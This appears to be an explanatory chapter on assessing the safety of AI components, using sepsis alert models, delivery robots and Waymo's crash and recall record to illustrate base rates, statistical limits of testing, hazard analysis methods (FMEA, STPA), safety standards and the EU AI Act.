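Accuracy, in the narrow sense of the share of all answers that are right, is especially misleading when danger is rare. If one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, a warning device that never gives a warning is useless, yet it is right 99.99 percent of the time.

Suppose a working device catches 99 percent of dangerous situations (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 99 percent of safe ones (its specificity). If 100 in a million situations are dangerous, it catches 99 of them and gives 9,999 false alarms in the 999,900 safe ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1 percent, are right. Its accuracy is 99 percent, which is lower than the 99.99 percent of the device that never warns.

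The base rate is the proportion of situations that are dangerous, and improving the device does not change it. For half of the alarms to be right at this base rate, the developers would have to raise the specificity to 99.99 percent, which means cutting false alarms a hundredfold.

Whether a hundred false alarms for each real one is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the delivery robot slows down for two seconds, the groceries arrive a little later. If a car brakes hard on a motorway, each false alarm creates a new danger. If the alarm goes to a person, they may stop paying attention to it.

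### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released such an alarm for sepsis, a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the first version of the model against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, about 7 percent. At the alert level they examined, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. By these counts, the model was right for about 80 percent of stays, compared with 93 percent for an alarm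 that never sounded.

The study's main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The model scored 0.63, well below the figure Epic had reported. One of the researchers did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and of little use to doctors. Two AUCs for the same model may therefore measure success at different tasks.

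The benefit also depended on what the staff were already doing. Of the 2,552 cases, only 183 involved a patient whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. In the rest, the model either missed the patient or flagged someone whom doctors were treating promptly anyway. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first Covid patient arrived, the university paused the alerts because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but notes that even correct alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of resources.

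These results are for the first version of Epic's model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different method and which hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it did better than the first version at every site. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, but more than 100 were still using the first.

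Most alerts were still false alarms, because sepsis is rare. With the alert level set to catch 60 percent of cases, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, and 20 percent of its flagged patients had sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUC was lower, at 0.85, but 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis because the base rate there was more than three times as high.

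These figures leave out some patients. The model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available. At Michigan this removed 30 percent of sepsis cases, and a hospital relying on the alarm would have had no usable warning for any of them.

Nurses and doctors also receive the model's output one alert at a time rather than one patient at a time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two ways of counting on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. The second version had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one when the results were counted by patient. When they were counted by prediction, and sepsis had to follow within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there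 were 24 false alerts for every true one. The hospitals had not tuned the model, which probably made both results worse. Wong and Currey's sites had tuned it, and the AUC by prediction there was between 0.75 and 0.85 over a twelve-hour window.

An obvious remedy is to silence further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated it, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suspect that early false alarms were silencing later, correct ones. Silencing did not change the model's scores, so the loss came entirely from how the surrounding system used them.

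### Fitness for use

A hospital deciding whether to switch on the alarm therefore needs something more specific than an AUC. Khlaaf argues more generally that risk can be assessed only against defined operating conditions, because without them a model has too many possible uses to examine. Engineers apply a similar idea in validation, when they check whether a system is fit for its purpose.

An AI component is fit for use if there is good evidence that the resulting harm stays within a stated tolerable limit when it does a stated task in a stated setting with stated users. For the robot's detector, the task might be to find people up to three metres ahead. The setting would be paved footways in daylight, on a robot with a bumper and a top speed of 1.2 m/s. The users would include people who share the pavement, such as children and wheelchair users, even though they never chose to use the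 robot. The limit might be one injury in so many thousand hours, and the company should not set it alone.

The second sepsis model may suit one use but not another in the same hospital. If a doctor has to respond to each alert because sepsis may begin within 12 hours, Wong, Currey and colleagues' figures imply 21 to 35 alerts for every correct one. If the alerts only add patients to a watchlist for the rest of their stay, the figures imply four to eight alerts for every correct one, which a nurse may have time to check. The hospital would have to find its own alert level for either use, since the score that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. It would also need evidence about harm. The study was not designed to provide that evidence and did not measure whether the alerts changed how many patients died.

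## What testing and driving records can show

Suppose the grocery company sets a limit of one injury in 10,000 hours of driving. It sends out ten robots for eight hours a day, and after a month they have driven 2,400 hours without hurting anybody. This record is weak evidence that the robots meet the limit.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance of an injury in any one hour, and assume that the hours are independent of one another. The chance of *n* hours in a row without an injury is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely such a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which it would happen only 5 percent of the time:

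(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms turns this into *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, after *n* trials with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For the robots it is 3/2,400, or one injury in 800 hours, which is more than twelve times the company's limit. To show that they meet the limit, the ten robots would need 30,000 hours without an injury, which would take about a year. If they injured one person during that time, the 3 in the formula would become 4.7, and they would need more than a year and a half in total.

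Showing by testing that a system meets aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour would take three billion hours without a failure. One machine running day and night would need about 342,000 years, and 10,000 machines would need about 34 years.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Even if nobody died, the result would show only that the cars were probably no deadlier than human drivers.

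The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that the system stays the same throughout, and that somebody notices every failure. If the detector misses a woman who happens to step aside, she isn't hurt and the failure never enters the count.

### What other evidence can add

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing cannot establish failure rates as low as aviation needs. They also considered a common workaround, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among their outputs decides the result. Three moderately reliable versions would form an extremely reliable system if they failed independently. But independence is a claim about very rare events, so checking it would take as much testing as checking the system's failure rate directly.

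Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as test results come in. An analyst who starts with no particular view and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only even odds of running for another 1,000. A feasible amount of testing can make an analyst confident in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ only if they were nearly that confident beforehand.

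What engineers can conclude from a test without failures depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that a system fails once in a billion hours, but see a 10 percent chance of a design error that would make it fail once in 100,000 hours. A million hours without a failure would be almost impossible if the error existed, so the chance of the error falls from 10 percent to about one in 200,000. If the suspected error would instead cause a failure only once in ten million hours, the same test lowers its chance from 10 percent to about 9 percent.

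So testing can remove large doubts but barely reduces small ones. The engineers' initial 90 percent has to rest on other evidence, such as a mathematical proof, a design simple enough to check completely, or long experience with nearly identical products. A mechanical speed limiter can have all of this evidence and a pedestrian detector has almost none, which is one more reason to give the speed limiter the job that must not fail.

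Software updates make earlier driving records weaker evidence of safety. Suppose the robots complete their 30,000 hours and the developers then retrain the detector on winter photographs. The new detector will probably be better, but none of those hours were driven with it. The old record applies to it only as far as the company can argue that the two detectors behave alike, and a network that has learned to find people in long coats may have become slightly worse at finding them in shorts. Repeating the old tests would catch some of these changes, but it is less likely to catch a change in how the detector handles something that happens once in 20,000 hours.

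### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven far enough without human drivers for some of these statistics to be informative. It is also the only American operator that publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. In September 2026, the company announced that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

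The data behind this claim cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that it had 55 fewer such crashes than the human benchmark, which implies about 3 crashes compared with an expected 58. For crashes with any reported injury, the figures imply about 183 compared with an expected 1,024. These counts include crashes that somebody else caused.

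Human drivers do not report every crash, so the comparison depends on how Waymo builds the benchmark. Waymo starts with police records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also assumes that 32 percent go unreported. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82.

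The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that companies must file on crashes of automated vehicles, covering 2021 to 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles and compared them with police records in the same cities. The table gives both sets of results. The intervals in Waymo's rows are calculated from the rounded counts above and cover only chance variation.

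| Comparison | Outcome | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Any injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Any crash worth reporting | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Nonfatal injury | 81% | 68–89% |

Insurance claims are a third source of evidence, one that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers over 25.3 million miles. The reduction was still 90 percent when the comparison was limited to drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance.

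Most of the remaining crashes do not look like failures of the AI either. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64. The newsletter Understanding AI looked at 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes, and the one arguably most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a front wheel came off.

The evidence for a benefit is stronger than the evidence for its size, especially in San Francisco. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles there, compared with 6.71 for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27. The two human rates cover different periods, and Waymo's includes the correction for unreported crashes, but these differences probably explain only part of the fivefold gap. Much of the rest is probably because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets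 its cars use. That weighting is reasonable because busy streets have more crashes, but it makes the 90 percent reduction Waymo reports for San Francisco depend on a model of how dangerous each part of the city is. Compared with Teoh and colleagues' human rate, Waymo's crash rate would be about half.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because a crash involving one has fewer people to injure. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Empty cars cannot explain all of the drop in injuries, because the number of crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell, by 82 percent, and airbags deploy in empty cars.

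Some critics object to the human benchmark. Streetsblog USA (2026) called it far too low. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a driverless car can beat it and still do worse than an attentive person. Teoh and colleagues consider the comparison with real drivers legitimate, but add that crashing less often than humans does not make a driverless service "safe".

There is not yet enough data to compare Waymo's rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. Nobody died in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. By the rule of three, the upper bound is therefore 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, while human drivers in the same places were involved in about 2.2. Waymo's total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but they assumed no deaths when they calculated that figure. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and acknowledges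 that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

Waymo also pools all its software releases, because splitting the miles would leave too few for each. In the first half of 2026 its cars drove nearly 4 million miles a week. Suppose one release stays on the road for four weeks, or about 16 million miles, without a serious crash. The upper bound on its serious-crash rate would be 0.19 per million miles, barely below the human benchmark of 0.21. The record is therefore good evidence about the average safety of the cars Waymo has been running, but much weaker evidence about its latest release. Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough using separate tests and a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). It then uses the crash data as a check.

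### Closed lanes and school buses

While this record was accumulating, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for roadworks. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes a recall notice that lists one event on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19. More followed in the Bay Area on May 18. In June, Waymo recalled its fifth-generation driving system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, counted 3,871 units. A recall of this kind is usually a software update that doesn't require taking cars to a garage.

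Waymo described the defect in its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A car might fail to recognise a construction zone, or might enter it by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In the second case, a better detector would not fix the problem, because the car could detect the roadworks and still enter them to avoid something its software ranked as worse.

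Waymo began installing new software on June 16, meant to detect closed zones and keep the cars out. Later recall documents, summarised in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), list eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. Those three involved a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident around the same time, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing the traffic.

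California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from November 11. A spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, even after the corrective action in May. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo stressed that the incidents on Highway 101 had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). It also limited its freeway service in other states.

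On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and for now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that did not always stay stopped when told to at junctions where a police officer was directing traffic. Waymo had already updated the software for that problem. Press reports give different numbers of vehicles. Rivers gives 4,488, covering the fifth and sixth generations of the system, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871. The lower number matches the June recall, so the reporter may have taken it from that filing.

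The school-bus problem has lasted longer. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo explained in a December 2025 filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that cars which had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes drove on too early. The Austin school district had documented 19 cases of cars passing buses and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it would do so.

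Waymo had updated the software by November 17, 2025, but its cars passed buses again in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is looking into those cases. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the update had worked. The Machine Record lists 2,895 vehicles in the query, compared with 3,067 in the original recall.

One reason NHTSA gives is that most of the incidents it identified came after the update. The update therefore did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have helped, because Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, compared with some 170 million in all the years before. To know whether the cars became less likely to pass a stopped bus, somebody would have to count how many stopped buses they met before and after the update.

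### How both records can be true

The crash comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, so its 95 percent figure does not cover the roads from which California has barred Waymo's cars. It also counts only crashes, which leaves out a car that enters a closed lane or stops at a junction during a power cut without a collision.

Even if some of these incidents had killed or seriously injured someone, the average would hardly have changed. Eleven closed-lane incidents in 40 days is about 100 a year. Suppose one in a hundred killed or seriously injured a road worker, and the comparison included freeways. In a year of about 200 million miles, human drivers at the benchmark rate would have 43 serious crashes and Waymo about 2. One more would bring Waymo to about 3 and reduce its advantage from 95 percent to a little over 92. Road workers would reasonably want to know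 about that extra crash, but nobody could detect it from the headline figure.

A safety record can also be strongest for the group that a specific hazard threatens. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did. A low overall crash rate is compatible with the school-bus hazard because cars encounter pedestrians all day but children getting off a bus only at certain hours and on certain streets.

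### Total harm or known hazards

People who think total harm should decide whether driverless cars stay on the road can point to the injuries the cars may prevent. If Waymo's benchmark is right, its cars prevent about 12 injury crashes in an ordinary week. Taking them off the road would send many of their passengers back to human drivers, and the resulting injuries would matter just as much even if the crashes were ordinary. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, wants driverless cars to be judged by data from millions of miles. He warned against overreacting to "a single viral video" in a statement cited by Smart Cities Dive. Waymo also cites a RAND study that modelled different release dates and found that waiting for near-perfect cars would lead to more deaths than releasing ones that were slightly better than people.

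This argument holds only if the benefit is real on the roads in question. No published crash comparison exists for freeways to weigh against the closed-lane incidents, so supporters would have to assume that the advantage on city streets carries over. The argument also depends on robotaxi trips replacing human driving. Teoh and colleagues note that the public benefit shrinks, or even reverses, if robotaxis add enough traffic.

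The opposing argument is that a good average does not entitle a company to leave a known danger in place. The road workers near Burlingame did not choose to ride in a robotaxi and gained nothing from the crashes robotaxis avoided in Phoenix. The risk to them was also unusual because thousands of cars run the same software and can repeat the same mistake. Three Waymos entered the same roadworks within a day, whereas we learn little about the next human driver when one ignores a closure. After April the company also knew about the danger, which makes the eleventh repetition of an accident that a recall was supposed to have prevented harder to forgive than an accident nobody could have foreseen.

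Applied strictly, this principle would forbid almost everything. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and drive into roadworks, and society still allows driving at night after a century of knowing about drunk driving. A company that records every mistake its cars make will always have a longer list of known hazards than one that doesn't track them. A recurring hazard is therefore not enough reason to shut down a service that prevents more harm than it causes.

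Regulators rarely have to choose between allowing a whole service and banning it. California left Waymo's cars on the city streets, where the evidence for them is strong, and removed them from the freeways, where they had a known fault and no comparable record. The right comparison for the closed-lane hazard is between Waymo's service with freeways and the same service without them. The millions of safe miles in Phoenix count equally for both, so they don't help decide between them. The restriction makes journeys longer, and may lead to some injuries if passengers take a human-driven car on the freeway instead. Austin's request was even narrower, since it would have kept the cars off the streets only while children were catching their buses. Both measures reduce the cars' operating domain, which is a simple way to use AI safely.

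## Working out how an AI component can fail

Designers need to know what could go wrong before they choose a speed limit, a second sensor or a smaller operating domain. The National Academies put hazard analysis first in a safety assessment, followed by ranking the risks and choosing a response to each. Detailed requirements, design and testing come after that. Analysts can start from a component and ask what its failures would cause, or start from the dangerous things the whole machine could do and look for their causes.

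### Starting from the component

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) uses the first approach. For each way a component can fail, a team writes down what the machine would do, how bad that would be, how someone could notice the failure and what the response should be. The table applies FMEA to the delivery robot's pedestrian detector. The severity scores are illustrative and run from 1 (a nuisance) to 10 (deaths).

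| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Means of detection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed person | Robot drives on and may hit them at 1.2 m/s | 8 | None in the detector's output; a separate distance sensor may show something solid | Brake on the distance sensor's signal; bumper cuts the motors |
| Phantom person | Robot stops for nothing | 3 on a footway, 9 on a tram line | Distance sensor shows free space | Creep forward; on a tram line, clear the rails first |
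| Wrong position | Robot brakes too late | 7 | Comparison with the distance sensor | Use the shorter of the two distances |
| Late output | Robot acts on an old image | 7 | Time stamp on each image | Slow down, then stop |
| Right output outside the operating domain, such as on ice | Robot sees the person but cannot stop in time | 7 | Thermometer, slipping wheels | Slow down and pull over |

The stopping-distance formula turns some of these rows into requirements. The robot starts braking 0.95 metres from a person, which includes a margin of 0.2 metres. If the detector places someone 0.4 metres too far away, the robot hits them at 0.8 m/s. The margin also covers an extra delay of about a sixth of a second, so the robot should treat output delayed by more than that as missing. If ice reduces braking to 0.5 m/s², the robot has to start braking 1.94 metres away, or 0.71 metres away if it travels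 at half the speed.

Many teams also score how often each failure occurs and how hard it is to detect. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, describes how to multiply these two scores by severity to get a "risk priority number", which teams use to decide what to work on first. Suppose a missed person scores 8 for severity, 4 for frequency and 9 for difficulty of detection, which gives 8 × 4 × 9 = 288. A phantom on the footway gets 3 × 7 × 3 = 63, and a phantom on the tram line, which is more severe but much rarer, gets 9 × 1 × 3 = 27. The missed person rightly comes first, but the phantom on the footway, which is only a nuisance, ranks above the one that leaves a robot stuck in front of a tram. Teams should therefore review the most severe failures whatever their risk priority number.

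Khlaaf considers FMEA unsuitable for AI for two reasons. The first is the objection to assigning failure rates to software, which weakens the occurrence scores but not the responses in the table. The second is that FMEA identifies defects in components, not dangerous behaviour of the whole system. The second objection is harder to answer, because some accidents happen without any defective component.

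### Starting from unsafe actions

STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis) is Leveson's method for finding such accidents. It treats safety as a control problem. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every command in the diagram, the team asks when giving it would be dangerous, when not giving it would be dangerous, and whether it could come at the wrong time, last too long or end too soon.

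The robot's planner sends a "stop" command to the brakes. When a person is in the way, it is dangerous to send the command too late or not at all, or to release the brakes while the person is still stepping aside. The FMEA has already found most of these dangers. But sending the command can also be dangerous, for example when the robot is crossing a tram line.

Suppose several people are waiting for a tram on the far side of the tracks. The detector reports all of them in the right places, the planner commands a stop at the correct distance, and the brakes work, so the robot comes to rest on the rails. The detector's FMEA has no row for this, because the output is correct and the robot is inside its operating domain. An experienced team might still have thought of it, but STPA leads a team to it by having them ask when "stop" would be unsafe.

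The team would then add a rule that the robot may not start to cross until there is room for it on the far side. If the crossing is six metres wide, the detector has to find people at least seven metres away, whereas finding them up to three metres ahead was enough on the footway. The supplier's recall figure for nearby pedestrians does not cover people that far away.

STPA can also include people and organisations. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, follows Leveson in counting operators and regulators among a system's controllers, and budget cuts among the disturbances they must handle. If the grocery company halves the staff who clean the cameras, the "clean the lens" command may come too late in a salty winter. STPA does not rank these problems by probability, and it can miss whatever the team leaves out of the diagram. It makes sense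 to use STPA with FMEA because the two methods start from different questions.

### Accurate outputs that lead to hazards

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) suggests a way to include correct but dangerous outputs when analysing a single component. A hazard contribution mode is a way that a learned component's output can lead to a hazard, whether or not the component has failed. The paper sorts these modes by whether the output is accurate and whether developers expected that kind of behaviour after testing. The table gives the paper's examples.

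| | Accurate output | Output with an error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | A car correctly measures its distance from an old lane marking that no longer applies | Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem too far away, and the car drifts out |
| **Unexpected** | A drone turns left to avoid an aircraft, as its training rewarded, where the rules require both to turn right | A car's detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

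The delivery robot could have a similar problem with a dog on a lead. The owner walks on one side of the footway and the dog on the other. The detector correctly reports one person, and the robot drives into the lead between the owner and the dog.

Smith and colleagues also distinguish an output that meets its requirement from one that is safe. If the detector's specification allows position errors of 0.3 metres but the robot's safety margin is 0.2 metres, an output can meet the specification and still be unsafe. The team therefore has to derive the detector's error limit from the robot's stopping distance, not from what detectors usually achieve.

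Smith and colleagues expect developers to deal with the expected modes mostly by prevention, such as adding old lane markings to the training data. Handling the unexpected ones depends more on checks during operation and on the rest of the system. An unexpected mode becomes expected as the team learns about it. Once somebody writes "dark clothes, dark background" in the analysis, that mode is expected, although the detector has not changed. The categories are therefore most useful as prompts, and Smith and colleagues present them as a guide to thinking alongside FMEA, not as a complete list.

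### Failures in data and training

A detector may miss people because of something that happened months before the robot reached the pavement. Schmitt, of the self-driving lorry developer Torc, Seifert, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, and their colleagues adapted a version of FMEA that manufacturers use on production processes. Their ML FMEA divides model development into eleven steps, from requesting data to studying how the finished model performs in use, and lists possible failures and countermeasures for each.

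The grocery company could use this list to look for the development faults that led the detector to miss pedestrians in November. Perhaps nobody requested winter photographs, or collecting them took so long that the season changed. The test images may have come from the same summer streets as the training images, so testing didn't reveal the problem. The list also covers faults that would cause other failures in the detector's table. For instance, if the camera and the distance sensor record at slightly different times, the training data may contain wrong positions. Schmitt and colleagues also advise against letting a model keep learning after release, because nobody would have tested what it learned.

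The method's main strength is that it makes a team examine every step instead of only the finished model. Many of the countermeasures are general good practice, though, and some do not fit the failures they are listed against. The paper recommends automating "feature engineering", the choice of what information to give the model, to counter wrongly scaled data. It recommends keeping records to counter poor feature engineering, but records would help the team find the mistake, not prevent it. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet demonstrated the method's benefits on a worked example.

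### What the standards ask

The car industry's standards separate malfunctions from other causes of harm. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken cable that cuts off a camera. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, as when a detector misses a child in a dinosaur costume. ISO 21448 calls for developers to analyse the training process and look for weaknesses in the machine learning specification and data.

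Learned components fit badly into the traditional process, in which engineers break requirements down into smaller ones until they can check the code against them. Nobody can write such requirements for a detector, and mathematical proof has offered little help so far. The National Academies judged in 2025 that methods for verifying neural networks were orders of magnitude behind the networks used for perception.

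The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018. In June 2026 ISO still listed one part of the third edition as a working draft and had scheduled the ballot on another for October. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third edition would be published in 2027, with the software part adapted to machine learning.

Two newer documents deal with AI directly. ISO/PAS 8800, completed in late 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including both malfunctions and insufficient performance. Its topics range from safety requirements and data quality to the evidence for a safety argument. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which is not limited to vehicles, discusses AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Winther and Fredriksen recommend the second of these, guarding the equipment with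 conventional technology.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information and sets no requirements. It dates from January 2024, and the British standards body still listed it as current in August 2026. The first part of a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. The third part gives examples, and comments on a draft of it closed in April 2026.

UL 4600 requires the developer of an autonomous product to make a safety case. The developer has to argue, among other things, that the training data are acceptable and that the learned functions can handle variation in their inputs. The National Academies cite the third edition, from 2023, which added self-driving lorries.

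Schmitt and colleagues complain that these documents specify what developers must show about machine learning but give little help with how to show it. ISO 26262 also may not cover the grocery company's robots, because it applies to mass-produced road vehicles and robots have their own standards. The company can still use the distinction between malfunctions and weaknesses that exist even when nothing malfunctions.

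### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of this into legal duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". The provider must declare this level, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The article says that robustness "may" be achieved through backup or fail-safe plans, but doesn't require them. *Recital 75*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when something abnormal happens or it leaves set boundaries.

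The EU AI Act gives no figure for "appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions on robustness.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

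The same regulation stopped Article 15 from applying directly to machinery, as was already the case for cars. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. These would cover the delivery robot if it counts as machinery. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

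The amended Act's definition of a safety component excludes AI that only provides convenience or better performance, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. The company therefore could not avoid the rules by calling its detector a convenience feature.

### From the analysis to a safety case

A safety case connects the results of these analyses to a conclusion about the whole machine. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a safety case as claims, evidence and the arguments that link them. The robot's main claim might be that it is acceptably safe on paved footways in daylight at up to 1.2 m/s. A claim for each hazard would sit below it, including one that the robot will not injure people its detector misses.

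The FMEA supplies the argument for that claim, which is that the distance sensor should stop the robot and, if it does not, the bumper should limit the injury. The evidence would be tests of the sensor on people of different sizes, measurements of stopping distance, and tests of how hard the bumper hits. For the tram line, the claim would be that the robot never starts a crossing it cannot finish, and the evidence would be trials at a mock crossing. The ML FMEA would support claims about how the company collected its data and trained the detector.

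Smith and colleagues offer a template for the part of the argument about accurate outputs. It requires evidence that each output is harmless or that something blocks it once it crosses a safety limit. One stated assumption is that the system can detect the crossing. In the dog-lead example, the detector gives no warning, so the claim depends on whether the distance sensor can detect a thin lead. A reviewer should check that before reading about the detector's accuracy.

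Traditional safety cases also assume a stable design with known ways of failing. Lee and colleagues argue that a safety case for AI needs continual updates from tests and from monitoring in use. Retraining the detector would mean rechecking every claim that relies on its test results, but not the claim about how hard the bumper hits, provided the speed and weight stay the same. A safety case that relies less on the model therefore takes less work to keep up to date.

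### Failures that nobody imagined

All these methods depend on people thinking of the possible failures. Somebody has to write "dog lead" in a table or draw the cleaning staff in a diagram, and a safety case can be complete on paper while leaving out the failure that eventually hurts someone. The National Academies describe streets as "open worlds", in which a system will meet new things even inside its operating domain. Dietterich's example is the Onewheel, an electric board that its rider balances on a single wheel. Designers who listed what their system might meet before the Onewheel went on sale could hardly have included it.

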